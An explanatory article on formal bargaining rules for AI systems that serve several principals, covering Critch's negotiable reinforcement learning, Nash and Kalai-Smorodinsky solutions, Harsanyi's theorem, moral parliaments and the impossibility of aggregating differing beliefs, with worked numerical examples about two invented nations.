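# Formal bargaining among stakeholders in designs for superintelligent AI

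## What it means for an AI to bargain on behalf of several people

Formal bargaining among stakeholders is a way to design AI systems that act for more than one person or group. The system holds a separate description of what each party wants, rather than a single goal, and a mathematical rule uses those descriptions to pick a plan that every party could accept. Economists worked out the main rules from 1950 onwards, and since 2017 a few researchers have applied them to very capable AI.

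*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) starts with two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. A couple who give conflicting orders to a shared household robot face the same problem on a smaller scale. Critch cares about the terms of the agreement because nations that fail to agree will each build their own system, and the resulting race will leave both less time to make their systems safe. If sharing looks unattractive or the negotiation is too hard, the nations will not build a shared system, and the question of whose values it should serve will hardly matter.

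### One machine, two nations

Coastland and Highland are two nations whose shared AI system will direct a long research programme. The nations and all their numbers are invented. Coastland mostly wants cheap energy, and Highland mostly wants cures for disease. Each nation is a *principal*, a person or group on whose behalf the AI acts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use the word for individuals, companies and states.

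A *policy* is a rule that gives the AI's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history of observations. "Work on energy" is a simple policy, because the AI does the same thing whatever it observes. A more complex policy is to build a pilot reactor in the first year, then spend the remaining years on energy if the pilot works and on medicine if it fails. The principals bargain over whole policies, so they can agree in advance who gets what in each outcome.

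A *utility function* puts numbers on outcomes such that a principal prefers the policy with the higher expected number. Coastland gives 100 to cheap energy, 30 to cures and 0 to neither. Highland gives 20, 100 and 0. Each scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, so Coastland's 100 and Highland's 100 are not the same amount of anything. *Expected utility* is the average of these numbers, with each outcome counting in proportion to how probable the principal thinks it is. In Critch and Russell's notation, lightly simplified, principal j expects from policy π

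E^j[U^j; π] = Σ P^j(s; π) × U^j(s),

where s runs over every possible course of events, P^j is j's probability for it and U^j is j's utility.

Suppose for now that both nations accept the same probabilities. The pilot works with probability 0.5. If it works, the energy programme succeeds with probability 0.9. If it fails, the AI starts the medical programme a year late, and that programme succeeds with probability 0.5. The test-first policy is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 52.5 to Coastland and 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 34 to Highland. If the AI instead pursues only one programme from the start, that programme succeeds with probability 0.6. If it switches between the two every month, neither gets enough resources, and the result is energy with probability 0.2, cures with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing.

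| Policy | Coastland | Highland |
|---|---|---|
| Energy only | 60 | 12 |
| Medicine only | 18 | 60 |
| Test first | 52.5 | 34 |
| Switch every month | 26 | 24 |
| No deal (each builds its own AI) | 25 | 30 |

A policy is *Pareto optimal* when no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Monthly switching fails, since test-first gives both nations more. The other three policies pass. So does a coin toss between test-first and medicine-only, which Critch's set-up allows: the machine draws a random number at the start, picks a policy by it and keeps to that policy for good. (Critch's first paper had a slightly looser definition, under which a policy fails only if some other policy is better for both sides. Critch and Russell tightened it.)

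Pareto optimality rules out little besides waste. Energy-only is Pareto optimal, even though Highland gets almost nothing from it. Critch concedes this limitation of his own theorem, noting that a policy that serves the first player and ignores the second is Pareto optimal, but no two nations would agree to it.

The missing piece is the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they strike no bargain. Negotiators call it the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Here it is the last row of the table, 25 for Coastland and 30 for Highland. Highland will refuse energy-only and Coastland will refuse medicine-only, because each does better alone. Both gain from test-first, Coastland by 27.5 and Highland by 4. Both also gain from the coin toss, which is worth 35.25 to Coastland and 47 to Highland, for gains of 10.25 and 17. Coastland prefers test-first, Highland prefers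 the coin toss, and neither deal wastes anything. A bargaining rule has to choose among deals like these. The best-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the feasible outcome with the largest product of gains.

The disagreement point is also the least reliable number in the table. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considers two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and it keeps to the simpler case in which neither can affect the other's well-being without consent. Nations that threaten to build rival AI systems can affect each other without consent. Highland's 30 depends on what Coastland would build alone, so each side has some reason to make the other's fallback worse and to overstate its own. Critch considers overstatement an unsolved problem, because a player who exaggerates what she could get elsewhere may win a larger share of control.

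### Wants, beliefs and weights

The formula for expected utility separates what a principal wants, U^j, from what the principal believes about how the world works, P^j. Everyday talk of "preferences" combines the two. An AI that acts for several principals also needs a *weight*, or priority, for each one, which is the number that multiplies that principal's utility when the AI chooses.

Suppose the AI maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, with weights that add up to 1. It picks energy-only if Coastland's weight is above about 0.75, medicine-only if it is below about 0.43, and test-first in between. Critch proves more generally that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises such a sum for some pair of weights. The parties can therefore almost replace a negotiation over endlessly many policies with a negotiation over one number. However, the coin toss is optimal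 only when Coastland's weight is exactly at the lower threshold, where it ties with test-first, medicine-only and every other lottery between them. The weight alone then doesn't determine which one the AI should run, and Critch also lists this among the gaps in his method.

Problems arise when the nations' beliefs differ. Suppose Coastland thinks the pilot reactor has an 80% chance of working, Highland thinks it has a 20% chance, and everything else stays the same. If each nation uses its own probabilities, test-first is now worth 75 to Coastland and 43.6 to Highland. Both figures have gone up, even though the policy and the nations' wants are unchanged, because each nation expects the test to come out its way, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the reactor.

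Critch and Russell assume that the principals have already discussed their beliefs and that neither sees a reason to change its mind, so more discussion will not resolve the disagreement. The designer must therefore decide whether the AI should use Highland's beliefs to judge how good a policy is for Highland and Coastland's beliefs to judge how good it is for Coastland, or use one shared set of probabilities for both. This choice arises only when the principals disagree about the facts, and most later designs make it differently from the 2017 theorems.

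### Extrapolated wishes and imagined parliaments

An older proposal avoids bargaining altogether. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should start from what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act where the results agree, without forcing them to agree. The strength of a preference counts as well as the number of people who hold it, so a muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky mentions political compromise mainly to keep it out of the starting rules, because he thinks people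 who must compromise on how to get rid of compromise will almost never manage it. He did share the worry about conflict that later motivated Critch, and one of his stated aims was to give people alive today no motive to fight over how the AI starts out.

Bostrom (2009) introduced bargaining in *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post on ideas he was developing with the philosopher Toby Ord, but the parties are moral theories rather than people. He asks how someone who does not know which theory is right should act, and imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates "bargain with one another for support on various issues" and then vote. They bargain believing that an action with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, though in fact the action with the most votes always wins. This false belief stops the delegates of a theory with 51%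 of the seats from ignoring all the others. Bostrom's example is a person who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness. The egoist delegates get their way on almost every issue but concede those that matter most to the utilitarians. The person might then give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

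Bostrom called this "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it left much unspecified, including how the delegates reach a deal. Philosophers have since tried to supply the missing details. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper, favours proportional chances voting, in which an action's chance of winning actually equals its share of the votes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, instead use bargaining theory, treating a decision as a bargain among parts of one person, each committed to a different moral theory.

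### From imagined bargains to computed ones

Later designs for AI changed both the input and the procedure. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a 2022 post by David Dalrymple (davidad), proposed that AI services should help each *stakeholder* (a principal in an actual design, with a recorded model of its preferences) express its wishes in a formal language. A "bargaining solver" should then compute what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and select a policy. In a question-and-answer exchange beneath the post, davidad expressly rules out coherent extrapolated volition as the aim. He treats that sort of ideal as a longer-term hope and offers his design as a stopgap to hold off catastrophe while people work out the philosophy.

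Formal records lose less than one might expect. If the record lists the outcome Fred wants, the diamond, and a sound model of the world supplies its location, his mistake about the boxes no longer matters. No one has to guess what a wiser Fred would say. But this works only if the AI uses a better model of the world than Fred's, because an AI that evaluated plans by his beliefs would give him box A, the wrong one.

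Using what people ask for loses the moral part of the extrapolation. Yudkowsky also imagines that Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but would be horrified by that wish if the hatred faded. Fred's extrapolated volition would leave out the wish, but a record of what he asks for would include it. Steve would then be protected by being a stakeholder with his own disagreement point, but anyone the designers leave out would not have that protection.

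The parties can read their records, dispute them and change them before the machine acts. Extrapolation offers no such check, though Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge" who would look at the final outcome and answer only yes or no. Critics can also inspect an explicit algorithm and test it on small cases, which they cannot do with a metaphor. But the parties can try to game an explicit algorithm. Critch warned that any method of learning principals' utilities and beliefs may reward them for misreporting both, and a formal record does not by itself make people honest.

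The main works appeared in this order:

- 1950: Nash publishes his solution to the two-person bargaining problem.
- 1955: Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gives the classic argument for maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities.
- 1979 to 2016: a series of theorems finds that no single set of beliefs and values can represent people who disagree about the facts.
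- January 2017: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which under its former name had published Yudkowsky's proposal, announces Critch's theorem in a blog post, MIRI's *New paper* (2017). Critch and Russell's version follows later that year.
- 2018: Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, take the result to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
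- 2022: davidad publishes the Open Agency Architecture.
- March 2024: davidad marks that draft as largely outdated and points readers to his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA.
- 2025 and 2026: researchers propose Nash bargaining as a target for aligning AI systems and study AI delegates that negotiate for people.

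## Choosing one policy when everyone agrees on the facts, 1950 to 1975

The classic bargaining rules assume that the parties assign the same probabilities to events and differ only in what they want. A small example is enough to compare these rules. Coastland and Highland again share an AI, with simpler numbers than before. Policy 1 is worth 10 to Coastland and 2 to Highland, written (10, 2). Policy 2 is worth (4, 8), and no deal is worth (2, 1).

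### Lotteries and weighted sums

Suppose the machine runs policy 1 with probability p and policy 2 otherwise. This lottery is worth 4 + 6p to Coastland and 8 − 6p to Highland. On a graph with one nation's utility on each axis, the lotteries form the straight line between the two policies. The same holds for any two options, so the set of achievable utility pairs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. Nash relied on this property and accepted that a fair bargain might let chance decide who gains.

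Because the achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of utilities. On the graph, the points that are better for both nations than a given Pareto-optimal point lie above it and to its right, and none of them is achievable. A straight line can separate two convex sets that do not overlap, so some line through the chosen point has the achievable set on one side and the better points on the other. The better points extend upwards and rightwards without limit, so the line cannot slope upwards. All points on such a line have the same value of w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the two nations' utilities and neither weight is negative. No achievable point has a higher value, so the chosen point maximises that sum. In the example the weights are equal, because Highland loses one unit for every unit that Coastland gains.

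The result fails without lotteries. Suppose there is also a policy 3, worth (6, 5), and the machine cannot randomise. Policy 3 is Pareto optimal, because switching to either of the others would hurt one nation. But no weighted sum picks it, because with weight w on Coastland and 1 − w on Highland, policy 3 beats policy 1 only if w is below 3/7 and beats policy 2 only if w is above 3/5. Once lotteries are allowed, policy 3 is no longer Pareto optimal, because running policy 1 with probability 5/12 and policy 2 otherwise gives (6.5, 5.5), which is better for both nations.

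### Harsanyi's theorem

The separating line gives weights for one point at a time, and different points may need different weights. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who chooses for a group must use the same weights for every choice, given three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires.
- The planner does too.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

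The planner's utility function then has the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

give or take a constant. The third premise does most of the work. It implies that two lotteries which give everyone the same utilities also have the same W, so W depends on nothing except those utilities. And because the planner and the people all value a lottery at the average of its prizes, mixing two options mixes their W values in the same proportion as everyone's utilities. Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves like this. The premises still allow negative weights. To exclude them, the planner must also prefer anything that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes.

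So if an AI maximises expected utility and respects its principals' unanimous preferences, it maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, whether or not its designers thought of it that way. (This holds only while everyone shares the same probabilities.)

Harsanyi's premises don't determine the size of the weights. A planner who gives Coastland 99 times Highland's weight satisfies all of them. Equal weights are not a neutral default, because the units are arbitrary. If both weights are 1, every mixture of policies 1 and 2 adds up to 12, and the planner is indifferent. Doubling all of Highland's numbers changes nothing about what Highland wants, but the policies become (10, 4) and (4, 16), and policy 2 wins by 20 to 14. If Highland's original numbers are halved instead, policy 1 wins by 11 to 8. In *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to combining rival moral views, Rethink Priorities raises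 the same problem for sums over moral theories, where the resulting recommendation may be "a mere artifact of differences in scale".

One remedy is to rescale the utilities so that every party has the same distance between its best and worst option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply this to a grant-maker torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Under the two theories, cash transfers score (10, 10), leaflets promoting veganism (20, 0) and the local eradication of a disease (15, 9). With equal ranges and equal weights, the disease project has the highest total. Then a fourth applicant proposes to study migraine by injecting rats with random chemicals, which scores (−50, 0). Nobody would fund this study, but it stretches the first theory's range from 10 to 70. Differences between the original three applications under that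 theory then count for a seventh of what they did, and cash transfers have the highest total. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over Pareto-optimal options, which would exclude the rat study.

### Nash's solution

Five years before Harsanyi's theorem, Nash had found a rule that needs no common scale. He assumed two highly rational parties who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's tastes completely. He measured each party's utility as a gain over its fallback, so in the example policy 1 gives gains of (8, 1) and policy 2 gives (2, 7). He required that the choice not depend on the units of either utility function, and he added three conditions:

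- Efficiency: the parties never settle on a deal if another deal would give both of them more.
- Symmetry: if the set of possible gains looks the same when the parties swap places, they gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the parties still agree on it.

Only the largest-product rule meets all these requirements. Under the lottery with probability p, the gains are 2 + 6p and 7 − 6p. They always add up to 9, so their product is largest when each is 4.5. That happens at p = 5/12, and the deal is worth (6.5, 5.5). Its product is 20.25, against 8 for policy 1 and 14 for policy 2. Doubling Highland's utilities doubles all three products, so the same lottery wins. (A footnote by Rethink Priorities claims that Nash bargaining also needs a common scale. For a given fallback that is wrong, because the unit multiplies every product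 equally.)

Nash's proof starts by choosing units so that the point with the largest product of gains is (1, 1). No achievable gains can then add up to more than 2, because a lottery that moved a little way from (1, 1) towards such gains would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) remains the choice when the extra options are removed.

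The same step shows that the Nash point maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each party's weight is one divided by its gain, because choosing units so that each party gains 1 means dividing its utility by that gain. In the original units both nations gain 4.5, so the weights are equal. After the doubling, Coastland gains 4.5 and Highland 9, so the weights become 2/3 and 1/3, which cancels the change of units. But both policies and every mixture of them then score 8, so the weights do not single out the lottery. Nor can anyone calculate the weights before finding the Nash point, which takes a search algorithm when there are many policies.

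Nash's rule nevertheless violates Harsanyi's second premise. A planner who follows expected utility theory never ranks a lottery above both of its prizes, but the Nash product ranks the lottery above both policy 1 and policy 2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note the conflict but do not count it as an objection in itself, since any rule that really differs from a weighted sum must violate some axiom of expected utility. The weights implied by Nash's rule also change with the options and the fallback, unlike Harsanyi's fixed weights.

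In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units of utility better off and Jack 5. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4. That deal has a larger total, 18 against 17, but a smaller product, 56 against 60. The Nash rule selects the deal with the largest product, so Bill gives up the ball even though he values it more than Jack does.

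When parties differ in size or standing, theorists raise each party's gain to a power before multiplying. If Coastland's power is 2/3 and Highland's is 1/3, the nine units of gain split 6 to 3, and the deal is worth (8, 4). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use this version, with the probability of each moral theory as its power. Dividing a theory into two identical copies then changes nothing, because the copies' powers add up to the original power. But with the plain product, if Highland could register as two stakeholders with the same wants, its gain would count twice and the deal would move to (5, 7). A designer who uses the plain product therefore has to decide who counts as one party.

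### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

Critics of Nash's conditions dispute independence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an objection from 1957 that when the most a party could get changes, its level of aspiration may change too, and with it the fair deal. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) that a slightly different list of axioms leads to a different unique rule for two parties. They replaced independence with monotonicity, which requires that if new options leave one party's best attainable result unchanged, the other party must not end up worse off.

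Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its fallback. Coastland could gain at most 8 and Highland at most 7. Splitting the nine units 8 to 7 gives them gains of 4.8 and 4.2, each 60% of the maximum, and a deal worth (6.8, 5.2).

Nash's rule can violate monotonicity in a way that looks unfair. Suppose engineers improve policy 1 for Highland, raising its payoffs from (10, 2) to (10, 5). Neither nation's best possible result changes. The largest product is now at policy 1, 8 × 4 = 32, so the Nash rule selects policy 1 alone. Highland gets 5, less than the 5.5 it had before. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the deal moves to about (7.8, 6.1), and both nations benefit.

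The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the opposite fault. If a treaty forbade any deal worth more than 7 to Coastland in the original example, the rule's old deal at (6.8, 5.2) would still be legal. But Coastland's largest possible gain would drop from 8 to 5, so the rule would move to (5.75, 6.25). Coastland would lose more than a unit because of a ban on deals the rule had not chosen anyway. The Nash deal would not change. Neither fault seems fatal to me, and in the original example the two rules differ by only 0.3.

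### Where the fallback comes from

Changes in the disagreement point can move the result much further.

| Fallback | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the original | (6.5, 5.5) | (6.8, 5.2) |
| (2, 4), better for Highland | (5, 7) | (5.6, 6.4) |
| (−3, 1), worse for Coastland | (4, 8) | (6.1, 5.9) |
| (4, 2), the worst each could get from either policy | (7, 5) | (7, 5) |

Under the Nash rule, Highland gains half a unit in the final deal for each unit that its own fallback rises or Coastland's falls. With fallbacks of (−3, 1), Highland gets its favourite policy for certain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule reacts less to that threat, because a worse fallback also increases the most that Coastland could gain. Even if Highland had only 1% of the bargaining power, the Nash rule would still choose policy 2 for certain once Coastland's fallback fell below −689. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt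 derive the general condition for such cases and ask whether they amount to fanaticism, in which a view with very little support dictates the choice.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's more basic complaint is that moral theories have no fallback. Theories do not really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several stand-ins, including the worst result for each theory, a lottery in which one randomly chosen theory dictates the action, and doing nothing, but find none uniquely compelling. The first is vulnerable to the rat experiment, which lowers the worst result from 10 to −50 for the theory that counts animals. With equal powers, this switches the Nash choice from the disease project to cash transfers, as it did for the rescaled sum.

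In Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool*, a simulation that helps donors divide a budget when they are unsure which moral view is right, the room for bargaining depends on the fallback, meaning what happens without a deal. By default, each worldview then spends its own share of the money as it likes. Rethink Priorities reports that bargains happen "somewhat rarely" under this assumption, because most worldviews already have a project that suits them well. If two worldviews have $100 each and different favourite projects, they will pool the money on a shared second choice only if each thinks it more than half as good as its favourite. Bargains are easier to find when the fallback is poor. If one worldview would fund gun rights and the other gun control, their spending cancels out, and both do better by giving to a poverty charity that neither ranks first.

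For people and states, unlike moral theories, what happens without a deal is a factual question that a designer can investigate. Making the choice of policy depend on this fallback also keeps each party willing to sign. If the fallback is (2, 4), the unweighted sum still rates policy 1 as equal to every other efficient deal, although Highland would refuse it.

The sensitivity also depends on the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a case with two extreme options, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), a compromise worth (0.7, 0.7), and a fallback of (0, 0). The Nash rule picks the compromise whenever each party has between 30% and 70% of the power. With equal powers, one party's fallback could rise from 0 to 0.4 without changing the choice. The two-policy example is unusually sensitive because lotteries are its only options between the extremes. A designer can therefore reduce the dependence on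 a doubtful fallback by finding better compromises. In the case of the rats, the stand-in can be the worst result among Pareto-optimal options only, which a hopeless extra proposal does not affect.

### Coin tosses and separate issues

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a weighted sum, mainly for two other reasons. One is how the Nash rule treats lotteries. It may recommend splitting a charitable budget between two causes, but it ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner just as highly, as long as both plans have the same expected value under each moral theory. Most people who want to split the budget would not accept the coin toss. Similarly, in the two-policy example, the nations never actually receive (6.5, 5.5). The machine draws a random number, Highland ends up with either 2 or 8, and a nation that loses the draw may regret having signed.

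The other reason is that the result depends on how the parties package the issues. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, a person must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to reducing extinction risk or to homeless people. One of her two moral theories puts most weight on the donation, the other on the killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, the Nash rule has her toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 under both theories. If they bargain over both choices together, each theory concedes the issue it gives less weight. She then donates to reducing extinction risk and lets the two die, which is worth 9 under each theory.

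Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a defect, because nobody can model every decision at once and any smaller set of decisions would be arbitrary. An AI that serves several principals can trade one issue against another if it bargains over whole policies, but not if its designers divide the work into separate negotiations.

### Which compromise people prefer

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people would accept the deals, which the axioms cannot settle. Adults in the United States imagined that a local health department had three proposals, each with a different benefit for three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper visits. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it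 by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, 203 against 153, but the product of the savings is about 13 times as large under the second.

The sum and the product agree in most scenarios. When every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, they disagreed in only 162 of 19,657. The researchers therefore tested scenarios where the two disagreed, and collected 216 responses under each of four conditions. Some participants saw a bar chart whose areas represented the sum, some a three-dimensional chart whose volumes represented the product, some both charts and some only the numbers. In each condition with charts, including the one that showed only the sum chart, between 145 and 165 responses favoured the product and between 24 and 38 favoured the sum. With numbers alone, 116 favoured the product and 37 the sum.

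The result without charts deserves less trust. When the two rules agreed on the best proposal, only 56 of 132 responses without charts picked it, not far above the third expected from guessing. With charts, the figure was between 85 and 100. The preference for the product also held against a rule that maximises the smallest benefit and against sums with a penalty for inequality, however heavy the penalty.

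Moore and colleagues also checked existing data and found that the sum and the product disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases from a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 from a well-known study of how self-driving cars should choose whom to spare. They gave the scenarios to early language models too, though the results are not evidence about current ones. The best of these models, a 2023 version of GPT-4, favoured the product even more strongly than people did, but in the scenarios with values of 1, 51 and 101 it often did no better than chance where both rules agreed.

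The human results support the product over the sum, but only in an easy case of bargaining. Outcomes were measured in the same unit for every group, either dollars or days, so nobody had to compare scales. All groups had the same fallback, participants could not choose lotteries, and the consequences of every proposal were certain. The study does not show whether people would still call the Nash deal a fair compromise if one group had secured more of the gains by threatening to walk away.

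## Why no single set of beliefs and values can represent people who disagree about the facts, 1979 to 2016

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. Economists who tried to extend it to people who disagree about the facts ran into a contradiction. The following requirements look reasonable one at a time but clash when taken together:

- Each principal ranks policies by expected utility, using his or her own probabilities and utility function.
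- The AI also ranks policies by expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one utility function.
- If every principal prefers one policy to another, so does the AI.

If the principals differ in both beliefs and values, the AI can generally meet all these conditions only by adopting one principal's beliefs and values and giving everyone else no weight. Economists call that principal a dictator, even if he did nothing to gain the position.

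### The theorems of 1979, 1989 and 1995

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) gave an early version of this result in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They studied procedures that turn any set of individual opinions into a group decision. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. Under these assumptions, the group's beliefs must always be those of one particular member.

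A designer might hope to escape by dropping the separation, for example by giving less weight to the beliefs of someone who stands to gain from them. Later theorems closed this route. In 1989 Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish published a result for two people, *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, which starts from the two people's preferences and does not require separate procedures for beliefs and values. (A Bayesian, here, is someone who maximises expected utility by their own probabilities and updates those probabilities on evidence by Bayes' rule.)

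Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the result to any number of people. He used Leonard Savage's axioms, which are conditions on a person's choices that guarantee the person acts as if maximising expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. He asked whether any acceptable group ranking exists for a single group with fixed preferences, so the difficulty arises even when a procedure doesn't have to work for every possible group.

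Mongin's result depends on which kind of unanimity the AI must respect. If it has to follow its principals only when all of them strictly prefer one policy, the only solution is a dictator. If it must also follow them when some prefer a policy and the rest are indifferent, no ranking meets the requirements. Even a dictator's ranking fails, because he may be indifferent between two policies when another principal is not.

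### The proof for two principals

In decision theory, a *state* is one complete way the relevant facts could turn out. The two principals assign probabilities p₁(s) and p₂(s) to state s, and utilities u₁(x) and u₂(x) to outcome x. The AI has its own probabilities p(s) and utilities u(x). All three utility scales are set so that the same outcome has utility 0.

The first step uses Harsanyi's argument, which requires the principals to agree only on the odds in the AI's own lotteries between policies. The argument therefore also applies when each principal calculates expected utility from their own beliefs. If the AI respects unanimous preferences, it must rank policies by a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with weights a and b.

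Next, look at what the AI gains from outcome x in state s alone. It must be the same weighted sum:

p(s) × u(x) = a × p₁(s) × u₁(x) + b × p₂(s) × u₂(x).

This holds for every state and every outcome. Adding it up over all states removes the probabilities, since each set sums to 1, and leaves u(x) = a × u₁(x) + b × u₂(x). Putting that back into the first equation and collecting terms gives

a × [p(s) − p₁(s)] × u₁(x) + b × [p(s) − p₂(s)] × u₂(x) = 0.

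Suppose neither utility function is a rescaled copy of the other, even with its sign reversed. Then the two terms cannot cancel for every outcome, so each must be zero. This means that either a is zero or the AI's beliefs match the first principal's, and either b is zero or they match the second's. If both weights are positive, p₁ and p₂ must therefore be the same. So if the principals have different beliefs, one weight is zero, and the principal with the other weight is the dictator. Mongin gives this argument for any number of people in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*.

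The pilot reactor shows what goes wrong. Coastland (80% sure that it will work) values energy at 100 and cures at 30, and Highland (20% sure) values them at 20 and 100. With a weight of one half each, the outcomes add these amounts to the weighted sum:

| Outcome | If the pilot works | If the pilot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap energy | 42 | 18 |
| Cures | 22 | 43 |

An AI with one set of beliefs and one utility function multiplies both figures in a column by the same probability, so the ratio of energy to cures must be the same in both columns. Here energy counts for almost twice as much as cures if the pilot works and less than half as much if it fails. Changing the weights makes the ratios match only if one nation's weight is set to zero.

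If the principals share their beliefs, the theorem doesn't apply and Harsanyi's weighted sum still works. If they share their wants and differ only in beliefs, an AI that averages the beliefs respects every unanimous preference. With three or more principals, there can also be exceptions by coincidence. Suppose a third nation gives the pilot a 50% chance and has a utility function equal to Coastland's minus three times Highland's. With equal weights, the three nations' sum matches an ordinary agent that gives the pilot a 65% chance, and no nation is a dictator. This works only because the third nation's numbers fit the other two nations' exactly. Mongin excludes such cases by requiring, roughly, either that no principal's beliefs are a combination of the others' beliefs or that no principal's wants are a combination of the others' wants.

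### Agreement for opposite reasons

If the proof is sound, a designer has to give up one of the requirements. Many economists have chosen to give up unanimity, since people sometimes agree on a plan only because they disagree about both the facts and the values behind it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either could back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man with these utilities wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both prefer the duel, by at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1. They can't both be right, and whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4, compared with 0 if they go home.

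An AI that judged the duel for each man by his own beliefs would approve it, but one that added up their utilities using any single probability for both would not, unless it gave one man more than five times the weight of the other. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society cannot cite the two men's agreement as a reason for the duel, though they do not claim that the duel is wrong. They credit Howard Raiffa with a similar example from 1968, in which all of a client's experts prefer one option but the average of their utilities and probabilities favours another. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

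Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. In his example, a poor country is deciding whether to let an international organisation build a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. One group welcomes the bridge because it expects a flood of goods, people and techniques to sweep away a way of life it considers backward. The other group wants to keep that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little convenience, because the neighbour's businessmen will take no interest. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it.

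He argues that one person's bare preference gives no one else a reason to act. An observer who acts for other people needs reasons, and under the unanimity principle can take them only from those people. When their reasons conflict, the observer needs a further principle to decide between them, which unanimity doesn't supply. This problem can arise even when everyone has thought carefully and chosen consistently.

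Spurious unanimity is easy to produce. Suppose the AI could promise Coastland and Highland either cheap energy if the pilot works and cures if it fails, or the reverse. Judging by their own beliefs, Coastland values the first promise at 86 and the second at 44, and Highland values them at 84 and 36. Both strongly prefer the first, because Coastland wants energy and expects the pilot to work, while Highland wants cures and expects it to fail. An AI that gave the pilot a 50% chance of working would be indifferent between the promises, so it would choose the second if that offered even a slight extra benefit.

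The same trick works when the disagreement is much smaller. If Coastland gave the pilot a 60% chance of working and Highland 55%, the AI could make its promise depend on both the pilot working and an independent draw with an 87% chance succeeding. Coastland would then put the chance of both at about 52%, and Highland at about 48%. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, even the slightest difference in their beliefs produces infinitely many such spurious agreements. The impossibility proof applies unanimity to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one, and the contradiction disappears without the spurious ones.

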